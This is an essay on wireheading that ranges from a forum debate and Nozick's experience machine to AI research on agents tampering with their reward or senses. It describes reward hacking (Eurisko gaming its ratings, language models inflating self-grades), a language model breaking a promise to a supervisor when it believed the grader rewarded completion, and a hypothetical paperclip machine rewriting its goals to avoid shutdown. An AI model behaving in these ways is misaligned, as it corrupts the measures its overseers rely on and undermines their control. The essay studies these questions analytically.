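# Wireheading versus pursuing real values, and whether the answer depends on how long the values last

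## The choice between real and counterfeit value

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly, without bringing about what it normally signals. The usual example is a person with an electrode in the brain who feels as if everything has gone well, whatever has actually happened. Philosophers of well-being ask whether such a person has lost anything, while theorists of rational choice ask whether an agent with clear goals would accept the electrode.

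Most of what people work for will end, including their families, their towns, and perhaps the human species. If the end is soon, that work can start to seem less worthwhile than a pleasure that is easy to get today. Perhaps an agent should pursue what it values if the results will last for millions of years, and choose wireheading if they will last a week, but it's also possible that duration doesn't matter.

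Two commenters on an online forum once argued the point. They disagreed about how to live in a bleak world, one in which nothing fragile survives. The commenter who defended wireheading began with people who grab what they can for short-term gain. All they get, on this view, is a fleeting illusion of contentment, and they rob and oppress others for it. Wireheading would supply the contentment without the victims. The defender then offered something gentler: people should find happiness in simple things, keep out of the competition for resources and, ideally, stop letting the whole mess trouble them. (The same commenter noticed, with some surprise, that this was more or less Buddhism.)

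That is a decent argument against robbing people, but it doesn't yet apply to someone who works for the good of others, because contentment isn't the aim of that work.

The other commenter, the objector, replied that gains do not have to be eternal or unbreakable to count. The two had argued before about a future they named after the economist Robin Hanson, in which a few centuries of human plenty give way to aeons of alien minds. The objector had not found that future hellish. To the objector, a bleak forecast meant only that the minds they cared about had decades or centuries to arrange matter, instead of billions of years. The objector did not consider this a convincing reason to accept "counterfeit utility", as they called it.

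Both the defender and the objector made concessions. The defender admitted to feeling irresponsible and worried when trying not to care about society, and wanted to aim for more than temporary gratification. The objector asked how the defender would feel about 10,000 years of cherished values followed by an alien or empty universe, and then about 10 million years. But the objector also admitted that they would choose "some wire-heading" if everything they cared about were going to disappear tomorrow, and suggested that the two of them might just be at different points on the same curve.

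The defender barely answered, saying only that a would-be deontologist (someone who judges acts by duties, not results) might be content to miss out on pleasure, given a consistent set of duties to follow. The objector took the defender to believe that billions of years justify real effort and a few centuries do not. That implies a crossover somewhere in between, and the 10,000-year question is a fair way to look for it. But "nothing fragile survives" is a claim about permanence, since something that lasts 10 million years and then perishes has not survived either. If only permanence justifies the effort, every finite span gets the same answer and there is no crossover to find.

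### Where the terms come from

Olds and Milner (1954), psychologists at McGill University, reported that rats would learn to do things when the only reward was a small electric current to certain parts of the brain. According to Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), they discovered this by accident, when an electrode missed its target and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current.

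The science-fiction writer Larry Niven imagined a human wirehead in his novella "The Organleggers", which appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and was later reprinted as "Death by Ecstasy". In the plot as summarised by SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), a detective in 2123, Gil Hamilton, learns that his old friend Owen Jennison has starved to death in an armchair, grinning, with a device in his skull that stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain. Niven calls the device a "droud" in the extract printed in AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy*. Jennison was once an asteroid miner, and miners in the story treasure their few possessions, yet the room contains none of his. A policeman suggests that perhaps he didn't notice his surroundings. Hamilton cannot believe that the man he knew would have chosen this, and he is right, because Jennison was murdered.

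Readers often also credit the 1969 story with the word "wirehead", perhaps wrongly. A contributor to the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* looked through the story and saw only "current addiction", then found "wirehead" in another Niven story, "The Defenseless Dead", from 1973. Another contributor remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but cited no page.

Yampolskiy (2014) also uses the term "counterfeit utility" in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, applying it to cases where someone seeks a reward directly and skips the productive behaviour that normally earns it. He cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for this broad sense of wireheading. Money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, but a forger prints it without producing either. Grades are supposed to measure what a student has learned, but a student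 who bribes a teacher or hacks into the school's computers gets the grade without the learning. Companies counterfeit product ratings in much the same way when they pay for flattering reviews. Yampolskiy's examples of human wireheading also include drugs, even ones as mild as caffeine.

The comparison with forgery is useful but can mislead. A forger fakes a measure of value that belongs to society, so he gets real groceries while other people bear the loss. Yampolskiy attributes the objection to wireheading to economic scarcity. He suggests that if machines could supply practically unlimited wealth, people who chose a life of artificial bliss would no longer be a drain on anyone and would attract less disapproval. That may well be true of the social objection, but it leaves open whether wireheaders make a mistake by their own standards, since they fake their own measure of value and bear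 any loss themselves.

The pleasure of sex with contraception, another of Yampolskiy's examples, is harder to call counterfeit. Sex became pleasurable because it led to offspring, and couples who use a condom have the pleasure without the offspring. Few of them would say they had cheated themselves, because they were not trying to have a child. So a reward is counterfeit only relative to somebody's purpose, and one has to know what the agent wanted before calling a pleasure counterfeit.

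### Reward, pleasure, utility, welfare and value

Suppose a woman's strongest wish is that her children thrive. When her daughter calls to say she got the job she hoped for, several things happen that people usually talk about as if they were one.

Her brain produces a reward signal, an internal measure of how well an agent is doing that makes the agent more likely to repeat what it just did. Reducing Suffering's *how likely is wireheading* explains that such signals evolved because they motivate behaviour that helps an organism survive and reproduce, and that an organism that can fake them concentrates on producing more fakes instead of acting effectively in the world.

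She also feels a glow, and pleasure is this felt part of the episode. It usually accompanies reward, but an experimenter can measure one without measuring the other. Olds counted how often a rat pressed a lever. In his own account, which Thompson reprints, he treated the rate as a measure of the animal's "desire", but it takes a further inference to say what the rat felt.

In decision theory, a utility function ranks outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. Utility in this sense is not a feeling. Suppose the mother compares two futures. In one, her children thrive, but she loses touch with them and never learns that they do. In the other, they are miserable but send her cheerful letters. If she prefers the future in which they thrive, that future has the higher utility for her, even though it brings her less reward and less pleasure.

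Many writers use "utility" more loosely, which causes much of the confusion. Yampolskiy treats "reward function" and "utility function" as synonyms, and the defender of wireheading in the forum exchange wrote of missing out on "direct utility", apparently meaning pleasure. If utility is the reward signal itself, then an electrode produces real utility. The phrase "counterfeit utility" makes sense only if utility and the signal can differ. It then means a high reading on an agent's measure of success that does not correspond to success in the world.

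The cheerful letters would be counterfeit in this sense too, although they please the mother by giving her a false belief, while an electrode produces pleasure directly. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would work like the letters on a much larger scale, by supplying a whole convincing life.

Welfare, or well-being, is how well the mother's life goes for her. She can knowingly accept a worse life to get what she most prefers, for example by working night shifts for years to pay for her son's training. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it, so on their view the letters do her no harm as long as she never learns the truth. Others think she is already badly off and doesn't know it.

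Finally there is what she values, which is her children's thriving. This is a fact about them, and she could be wrong about it. Genuine value-pursuit means acting to bring it about, whether or not she will ever see the result. (Whether her children's thriving is also good in some sense that doesn't depend on anyone's caring about it is another matter, and the forum exchange never raised it.)

Now suppose that she buys a droud. Her reward signal goes up and, presumably, so does her pleasure. Her children's lives don't change, unless she starts to neglect them. If the hedonists are right, her welfare has improved. Whether her utility has increased depends on what she wanted. A reward maximiser, an agent whose utility is its own reward signal, would have got what it wanted. But the mother as described is a world-directed agent, whose utility depends on how her children are doing and not on her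 readings of how they are doing, so the droud has not increased it.

She need not treat this as all or nothing. Yampolskiy reports an anonymous writer's suggestion that wireheads might be more active and productive than other people, because pleasure and motivation are so closely connected, and adds that temporary wireheading might serve for rest or training. He contrasts this with the view that a civilisation of blissful wireheads would have no art, love or scientific discovery. Both could be right about different amounts of wireheading. An hour with the droud that left the mother better able to help her son would be part of pursuing what she values, but Jennison's weeks in the armchair plainly would not. The choice is hard when time spent on one takes time from the other, and that is when the objector's "some wire-heading" needs a justification.

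### Four quantities that the exchange runs together

The commenters used "fleeting", "fragile", "centuries or decades" and "tomorrow" interchangeably, but they were talking about at least four different things: how long the agent lives, how long the things it values last, how long any mind will hold those values, and how likely their loss is. The right answer may differ for each, and the mother's case shows how.

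Suppose her doctor gives her a month to live, and her children are young and healthy. The droud can now give her at most a month of pleasure. A will, a letter of advice or a reconciliation between two siblings who no longer speak could do good for fifty years. Her short lifespan is therefore a reason to act in the world, if she cares about what happens after her death. The objector clearly did care, and told the defender that the minds that mattered included the objector's own and many others.

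If the facts were reversed, so that the mother would live for another thirty years and her children would die within the month, she would have plenty to do for them during that month. Afterwards nothing she did could make them thrive, and if she cared about little else, the case for the droud would be much stronger. The objector's concession about tomorrow concerns a slightly different case. If everything the objector cared about vanished tomorrow, the objector would presumably vanish too, and the electrode could provide only a day of pleasure. That is no longer than a day with one's children, so the short time can't by itself favour the pleasure.

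How long any mind will keep holding the mother's values is a further question. Her descendants might flourish by their own standards for a million years and come to care about nothing that she would recognise as a good life. The objector's "alien or empty universe" covers both a universe where her line has died out along with everyone else and one where there may be billions of minds, some of them her descendants, with other aims. How much the alien universe should bother her depends on the value. A language or a religious tradition lasts only as long as somebody cares to keep it up, but a child can thrive whether or not anyone approves, so a mother who wants that for her own children may not mind much what people want in ten thousand years.

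"Fragile" properly describes a probability of loss, which "nothing fragile survives" turns into a certainty. Suppose a disaster is certain to kill the family line in exactly 100 years. Compare a disaster that has a 1% chance of striking in any given year. The average wait is again 100 years, but the family has a 37% chance of outlasting the century and a 13% chance of lasting two. Somebody may also be able to reduce the 1% risk. Halving it would double the average wait to 200 years, whereas if the date is fixed and certain, people can only improve the years before it. So fragility can be a reason to make an effort. If the mother's children were in no danger and needed nothing from her, she would have less reason to stay away from the droud.

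## Which agents would choose the counterfeit

Theorists of artificial agents have tried to turn the mother's reason for refusing a droud into a general argument, mostly because they feared that a powerful machine would learn to trigger its own reward and stop doing its job. Their agents are much simpler than people, but we can specify each agent's goal exactly and work out what it would do. Small differences in how we define the goal matter a great deal.

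### The chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagined a chess-playing robot with a register in its memory that counts the games it has won. If the robot's goal is to make that number as large as possible, a clever enough robot will notice that it can increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro compared this to the rat hitting its lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. A robot whose goal is to win games would get no closer to that goal by editing the register, which only records its wins.

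In a written version that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro explained how the second robot would work this out. The robot's model of the world includes the robot itself, so it can predict how many games it would win if it edited the register. It predicts that it would spend its time adding to a number and win fewer games. It therefore leaves the register alone, and would work hard to stop anything that might turn it into a robot that edits the register.

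The general argument has five premises:

1. An agent takes whichever action it expects to lead to the outcomes that its utility function ranks highest.
2. Changing itself is one more action, and the agent judges it by the utility function it has now, not by the one it would have afterwards.
3. The present utility function of a world-directed agent ranks states of the world and gives no credit for a high reading as such.
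4. Wireheading raises the reading and leaves the rest of the world as it was, or makes it worse, because an agent busy with its own reward does less of everything else.
5. The agent can foresee all this.

It follows that a world-directed agent will decline to wirehead, unless wireheading happens to be a means to something it wants.

People often resist the premise about the present utility function because a wirehead would be so contented afterwards. Yampolskiy quotes an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that makes the premise easier to accept. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. After taking it, he would be glad of every murder. But before taking it, he doesn't want anyone to die, and he can see that the pill would lead to deaths, so he refuses.

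The same reasoning leads the first robot to protect its goal of raising the register. It will refuse a pill that would make it care about chess, since time wasted on chess would leave it with a smaller number. The tendency to preserve one's goals therefore can't by itself explain why an agent turns down wireheading. It preserves whatever goal an agent already has, whether that goal is about the world or about reward, and neither robot makes a mistake by its own standards.

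Some agents can be designed not to judge by their present utility function. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch compared several designs facing a bargain in which the agent gets maximal utility for the rest of time if it agrees to become a simpleton that takes the same action at every step. One design judges everything by the utility function it will have at the end, so it always accepts, because the simpleton will be perfectly satisfied. Another adds up the utility it will register at each step, measured by the function it has at that step. This agent accepts if the later bliss outweighs the loss as measured by its present function, and Heinisch expected the outcome to depend heavily on how many steps remained. A longer future then makes wireheading more attractive, which is the opposite of what the objector in the forum exchange supposed. Heinisch thought this agent was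 rather like people who choose bliss over the power to achieve things, especially when they had little chance of achieving much.

Another kind of agent judges by its present goals but assumes that it will keep them. A commenter on Heinisch's article gave an example of how this can fail. The agent must send the letter A or B, and then A or B again. Under its present function, AA is worth 10, BB is worth 1, BA is worth 0 and AB is worth −1. Between the two choices, a program will rewrite the function so that AB is worth 10 and AA is worth −1. An agent that ignores this sends A, planning to send A again, but its altered self sends B. The result is AB, the worst outcome by the original function. An agent that foresaw the change would send B first and settle for BB. A person who tries a droud for one evening, intending to go back to work in the morning, may be making the first agent's mistake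 if the evening will change what they want.

### Reasons to change one's own goals

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their utility functions. All three arise because a utility function has to be physically stored somewhere, such as in a computer's memory. An agent might have an unusual function that refers to itself. If the function values the total time for which its stored copy reads zero, the agent satisfies it best by overwriting it. Another function might take up so much storage that the agent does better to delete parts it never expects to use. In a conflict, an agent may want to deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even revenge that leaves it worse off. If its enemies can see this desire, they may leave it alone. Omohundro credited this last case to Carl Shulman and found it the most interesting.

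*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this last case at length. It describes a machine that cares only about how many paperclips exist, and whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. The machine could promise to look after them, but they would correctly suspect that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give the programmers' wishes the same weight as paperclips. It makes this change because, judged by its original utility function, the paperclips it expects to make afterwards are better than the smaller number it expects if it is switched off.

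Miller and colleagues argue that a machine that wants more paperclips can't always adopt a new behaviour and keep its old goal, because the useful behaviour sometimes includes changing the goal. They imagine a villain who will destroy everything an agent values unless it changes its utility function, and who can read the function with a scanner, so the agent can't just pretend. They say an agent should change its function if and only if it expects to do better as measured by the old one. In most cases this will happen only when the agent cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe its function.

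These agents still judge the change by the goals they have when they make it, so the cases fit the general argument. But they show that a world-directed agent would accept wireheading if refusing did enough harm to what it values. If the villain threatened to kill the mother's children unless she spent the rest of her life attached to a droud, she should probably attach it.

### The delusion box

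The chess robot could edit its register directly, but most agents know the world only through their senses. An agent that can tamper with its senses may not need to change its goals at all. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies this possibility by adding a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with any other. The agents are idealised: they have unlimited computing power and, in this part of the work, nothing can destroy them. Ring and Orseau offer "statements" with supporting arguments, not full proofs.

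The first agent is a reward maximiser. Its reward at each step, between 0 and 1, is part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. The only uncertainty is whether the box exists. Let P be the agent's probability that it does, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

- If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 whenever the box exists. Even if it gets nothing otherwise, the attempt is worth at least P.
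- If it doesn't try, it gets r when there is a box and at most 1 when there isn't, so abstaining is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which equals 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent will certainly use the box once the lowest value of trying exceeds the highest value of abstaining:

P > 1 − P(1 − r)

Moving the terms in P to one side gives P(2 − r) > 1, and so

P > 1/(2 − r).

If the agent earns 0.5 on average by honest means, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 2/3. If it earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. An agent that does well honestly needs to be surer of the box, but as long as r is below 1, some level of confidence is enough, and the agent can become more confident by exploring.

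Ring and Orseau say that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point because the calculation favors abstaining, by assuming that the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. Suppose instead that the agent expects 0.5 in either world if it abstains, and nothing if it tries to use a box that isn't there. Trying is then worth P and abstaining is worth 0.5, so the agent tries to use the box as soon as P exceeds 1/2.

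The threshold does not involve time. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, proved a related result for an agent that can always take an action with the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most some smaller amount per step. An agent that chooses the honest action now gives up at least the difference between the two, however much it discounts the future. So a reward maximiser that can wirehead safely will do so whatever its time horizon.

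Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it can still choose the box. It gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value. Ring and Orseau defined the goal as a certain sequence of observations, which the box can produce. If faking success takes s steps and real success takes n, then using the box is worth at least P × 2^(−s) and abstaining is worth at most 2^(−n), so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(s − n). If the agent can fake success in 3 steps and achieve it in 10, that threshold is 1/128, so a suspicion of less than 1% is enough.

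This agent is like a mother whose goal is to hear that her children are well. Cheerful letters fully satisfy that goal even if they are forged, and forged letters arrive sooner. So an agent with a goal other than its own pleasure isn't necessarily world-directed, because the goal may still be about what the agent sees.

A third agent, which gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly, also uses the box. It programs the box to show a sequence so regular that the agent's predictions can't be wrong.

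The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, so it seeks observations it can't predict. It learns nothing about the world outside the box from observations it wrote itself. By relying on the box, it could at best establish that its world contains one, whereas looking outside would rule out more hypotheses. Ring and Orseau concluded that the optimal version of this agent won't use the box consistently, and they expected a version that is still learning to behave similarly.

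Ring and Orseau also compared the deluded agents with people on drugs, and thought the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents resembled them more closely than the reward maximiser did. Those two agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them to the world. The reward maximiser needs to fake only the reward, so it can go on reasoning and taking in accurate information about everything else.

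### Putting the world into the goal

Few people want to be knowledge-seeking agents. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looked for a fix that would work for ordinary goals, starting with the example of his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he was confident from his mental model of the house that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he wanted the dogs to be well, he had a reason to avoid delusions that would spoil the model.

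Hibbard proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of the modelled world. The agent still depends on its senses for information, but a pleasant observation no longer counts as success in itself. If the agent knows that it programmed the observation, receiving it doesn't make the modelled world any better.

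One of his examples is a guessing game. A switch stays on or off for four steps, then resets at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position, and it can also replace what it sees with anything it likes. The agent chooses to keep watching the switch, because it then guesses right on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average score of 0.875. If it permanently replaced its view of the switch, it would lose track of the position and guess right only half the time, for an average of 0.5.

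Hibbard acknowledged the limits of his argument. He had shown by examples, without a general proof, that such agents can avoid delusion. Someone also has to specify the goal, such as "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned its model, and the agent may never find anything in the model that fits. The agents in his examples keep observing because their world is partly random. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had finished learning would no longer value observation. It would have no reason to prefer the delusion, but it would also no longer avoid it out of a need for information.

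He also proved that an agent won't rewrite its utility function to enjoy delusion, provided that its discount rate is constant, nothing in the environment can read or alter its program, and it changes the function only for a strict improvement. The proof doesn't require a model-based utility function, so it applies equally to a reward maximiser, which would also keep its existing goal. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard used himself as an example. He wrote that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict, from his model of the world, that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now. But a bad model can be fatal in simpler ways, for example if someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

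*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a simple condition under which Hibbard's argument works and a case in which it fails. The paper divides the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, which is whatever the agent's sensors do to the incoming signal. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, then the expected utility of an action depends only on how likely it makes each inner state, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with its sensors.

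Their counterexample works because an agent's sensors are part of the world. A utility function over states of the world can therefore give its highest value to the state in which the agent's sensors report the maximum. An agent with this function tampers with its sensors just as a reward maximiser does. To rule this out, utility must depend on parts of the world other than the agent's own readings, as the mother's does.

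Everitt and Hutter also considered an agent that is unsure what it ought to value and learns this from its rewards. Their chess player thinks it 2/3 likely that losing is bad (utility −1) and 1/3 likely that losing is good (utility 1). It can lose, steer for a neutral position worth 0 either way, or lose and jam its reward sensor at 1. Under its learning rules, a reward of 1 after a loss can only mean that losing is good, so if it jammed the sensor, it would become certain of this and assign its loss a utility of 1.

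They propose restricting the agent to actions after which the rewards it expects to observe match those its current beliefs about value predict. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. You shouldn't conclude that there is milk inside because you decided to look, only because you saw it, and holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes is cheating. They proved that an agent following this rule evaluates each outcome by its current beliefs about what is valuable. Losing is then worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1), or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, and it requires the agent's beliefs about rewards to agree with its beliefs about values whenever its sensors work properly.

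Many people are unsure whether achievement or contentment matters more. If someone tries to settle this by taking a drug that makes contentment feel like the only thing that matters, the feeling is poor evidence, because the drug would produce it whichever answer was right.

### Yampolskiy's dissent

According to Yampolskiy, most researchers who had considered the question by 2014 believed that sufficiently advanced agents would choose not to wirehead. He disagreed, and called the problem unsolved. His main objection was that nobody can predict all the consequences of a change to themselves. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, but an agent that finds a pill in real life has to work this out. If an agent judges the effects of such changes with 99% accuracy, one decision in a hundred will be wrong, and a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second will make wrong ones as soon as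 someone turns it on.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. An agent could make trillions of decisions a second without considering trillions of changes to its goals. An agent that knew it was right only 99% of the time could refuse every pill it hadn't been able to analyse, and so could Gandhi. Most errors in rewriting a goal would presumably produce some other goal or a broken agent, and only a few would produce a wirehead.

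Yampolskiy's case is stronger when values change without a clear moment of decision. He observes that most people object to someone altering their values directly, but don't usually mind when advertising or education does it gradually and indirectly. An agent that learns at all can't refuse every experience that might change it.

He also describes a program that failed in roughly the way he fears. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s, looked for interesting discoveries and could rewrite its own rules for judging them. One night it changed those rules to rate making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries, then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning. Another time, a rule appeared that only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those responsible for them, which earned it a very high rating. Eurisko had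 goals beyond its own scores, but it apparently lacked a model of itself good enough to predict what these changes would do. Lenat solved the problem by putting the code for judging success where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

Yampolskiy's most speculative worry is that an agent that fully understands its own design may conclude that its real aim is to fulfil goals, whatever they are. It would then have a reason to swap hard goals for easy ones. But an agent that ranks outcomes by the number of chess games it wins has no such general aim, and would have to acquire one before it had a reason to swap.

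### Which kind of agent is a human being?

The claim that intelligent agents refuse to wirehead has to account for the people who don't refuse. Yampolskiy argues that this is because people don't have explicit utility functions and pick up their goals more or less arbitrarily. On his account, someone without a strong purpose has no reason to prefer anything else to wireheading, while someone with a goal they would never give up is practically immune. Between these extremes, the more committed people are to their goals, the less likely they are to wirehead. He suggests that the tendency rises when people achieve their one big ambition or lose what they lived for, such as a child. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, but the suggestion fits the objector's concession about "some wire-heading" if everything were about to disappear.

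Other people doubt that human beings are world-directed at all. In one online debate about why anybody would refuse wireheading, the sceptic argued that people confuse their feelings about a predicted state of the world with caring about the state itself. On this view, people pursue whatever they expect to be rewarding. If they get it and feel nothing, they decide that they predicted badly and try something else.

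The mother can act only on her own beliefs and feelings about her children, but every agent has to decide using something inside it. A paperclip maximiser picks the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, and that expectation is a number in its memory. If someone offers to replace the number with an enormous one, the machine's present model predicts no extra paperclips, so it has no reason to accept. Likewise, when the mother signs a will that she hopes will help her children after her death, she may feel satisfaction as she signs. If she wanted only that satisfaction, she should be just as happy to take a pill that produced it and leave the will unsigned. Some people might honestly say they would be. People may differ on this, in which case neither side of the debate is mistaken about itself.

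*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent trained by reward need not be a reward maximiser. The argument covers both people and machines that learn by reinforcement, a training method in which rewards make certain behaviour more likely. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so your interest in pizza and friends is what grows stronger.

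Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot that receives a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is more likely to come to care about rubbish than about the reward, because the rewarded thoughts were about rubbish. It could in principle learn to care about the reward, but if the bin stood in a blue room it could also learn to care about blue walls, and nobody expects that. Once the robot is clever enough to understand its reward button, it will see that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that neglects rubbish. Turner thinks people usually refuse to wirehead for the same reason, because they have already learned to care about things like dogs and can see that a wirehead wouldn't.

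Turner limits the argument to certain training methods and holds the wider model weakly. The argument still allows for wireheading. Someone who sits in the pizza shop thinking "this is going to be so rewarding" will have that thought strengthened, and may gradually come to care about reward itself. Turner accepts that some people care about reward strongly and many care about it a little.

Recent experiments on language models offer some evidence on this but don't settle it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies on invented documents, so that one copy learned that its automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy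 then promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So training made the model much more responsive to what it believed would earn reward. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Africa and Ting let two small language models set their own rewards by grading their own work. When one of them wrote summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. This meets their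 definition of wireheading, but every high grade in this set-up strengthens the habit of giving high grades, so the models could have acquired the habit without caring about reward at all, much as Turner would predict.

A trained model can stop learning when its designers release it, but people keep learning. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent aims at from the measure of success that shapes those aims, and points out that creatures like humans pursue their aims while those aims are still being shaped. The mother acts for her children today, and today's rewards help determine what she'll act for next year. If she used the droud often enough, it could change what she wants without her deciding to change it. Her present goals give her a reason to foresee this and stay away, but she may not foresee it.

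A person can be a different kind of agent about different things. Turner supposes that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. Far fewer parents would accept the pleasure of their children's success in place of the success itself.

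## Whether a counterfeit life can be good for the person living it

A parent who turns down the pleasure of her children's success because she wants the success itself shows what she prefers, but she could still be wrong about her own welfare. People often want things that leave them worse off, so perhaps she would have a better life with a droud. Hedonists have to take this possibility seriously. Few philosophers today are hedonists, and those who reject hedonism usually cite Nozick's experience machine as their reason.

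### The machine and the wire

Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and again, more carefully, in *The Examined Life* (1989). In the later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reprints, the machine can give you any experience, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace, exactly as it would feel from the inside. It has a library of suggestions in case you run out of ideas. You would enter for life and forget having chosen to, so you would never suspect that your triumphs were fake. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everybody, so nobody needs you to stay outside and help.

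Unlike Nozick's machine, a droud gives pleasure without an imaginary life to go with it. Jennison could have looked up from his armchair and seen a bare room, where somebody in the machine would have seen a cheering crowd. The machine's users are wrong about nearly everything, but they can strive, make decisions and fall in love inside the illusion. A wirehead can feel pleasure without believing anything false or doing anything.

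Objections to one device therefore don't always apply to the other. If the machine is bad for people because it deceives them, that objection doesn't apply to the wire. But if it is bad for them because they have no real friends and achieve nothing, the wire is at least as bad.

### The argument against hedonism

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces Nozick's objection to two premises and a conclusion:

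1. Plugging in would not be best for the person who did it.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for that person.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

Readers often take Nozick to support the first premise by pointing out that people don't want to plug in. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) argues that this would be a bad inference and that the word "matters" makes it seem better than it is. Rain matters to me if I care whether it rains, but my welfare may not depend on it. Nearly everyone wants to be rich, yet plenty of people live good lives without wealth.

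A critic could reply that people want money only for what it buys. So Silverstein imagines tobacco companies adding a chemical to cigarettes that makes most of the world crave smoking for its own sake. The smokers don't enjoy it, they neglect everything else, and they refuse a cure because all they want is the next cigarette. It's hard to believe that smoking makes their lives go well.

Bramble thinks that Nozick never made this inference. Nozick wrote that "the connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it", and that this is why we desire it. On Bramble's reading, the question of what we would choose is only there to help us picture the case, and Nozick then relies on our finding it obvious that life in the machine isn't the best life for someone. Fred Feldman, whom Bramble discusses, doubts that the 1974 passage is about welfare at all. It never mentions welfare, and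 Nozick may only have meant that people care about more than their own experiences. Read that way, the example would show that many people are world-directed agents, and Samuel Scheffler has used it in much this way, but it would not count against hedonism.

Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that the thought experiment can't support any theory of welfare. Using it means treating people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them. This makes sense only on a desire theory, which holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Desire theorists who rely on the experiment therefore assume their own conclusion, and people who reject desire theory have no reason to accept the preferences as evidence.

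Bramble's reading avoids this objection because it makes the first premise a judgement about welfare, and we could make the same judgement about a sleeping stranger who never chose anything. But it gives a hedonist who doesn't share that judgement little reason to accept the argument, since the judgement's only support is that most people find it obvious.

Silverstein accepts that they do and tries to explain why. He argues that happiness shapes what we want. Someone who enjoys studying philosophy comes to want to study it for its own sake, and would carry on for a while even if it stopped being enjoyable. In the same way, we learn to want contact with reality because deception usually ends in suffering. We also learn not to chase happiness directly, because people who do tend not to find it, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism. The machine is an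 exception to both lessons. It deceives people without making them suffer, and it makes them happy even when happiness is all they are after. We recoil from it anyway because we acquired our feelings in a world without such machines.

Silverstein concludes that the recoil is poor evidence against hedonism. He also thinks that if all our desires lead back to happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself.

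The first conclusion is more convincing than the second. Turner uses a similar psychological account to explain why people come to care about things other than reward. But we can't infer what makes something good from where our desire for it came from. Otherwise we could go back another step, from the pleasure of sex to the offspring that explain it, and conclude that the offspring are good for us and the pleasure is not.

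The point about unfamiliar cases also applies to our trust in pleasure, which we learned in a world where pleasure usually came with something useful. If our horror of the machine is unreliable, so is any feeling that a lifetime of electrically produced pleasure must be good for us.

In reply to Silverstein, Bramble asks how wanting contact with reality would lead someone to judge that it is good for other people too. He also asks which judgements about welfare Silverstein would still trust, since every theory has to start from some. Finally, he offers himself as a counterexample, because he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake but still finds it highly intuitive that plugging in isn't best. This admission is striking because he has defended a form of hedonism elsewhere.

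A hedonist who accepts the first premise has to reject the second. Feldman suggested that pleasure in something true adds more to a life than the same pleasure in something false, so the machine's pleasures count for less. This view is still called hedonism, but it lets truth affect how well a life goes, which is close to what Nozick wanted.

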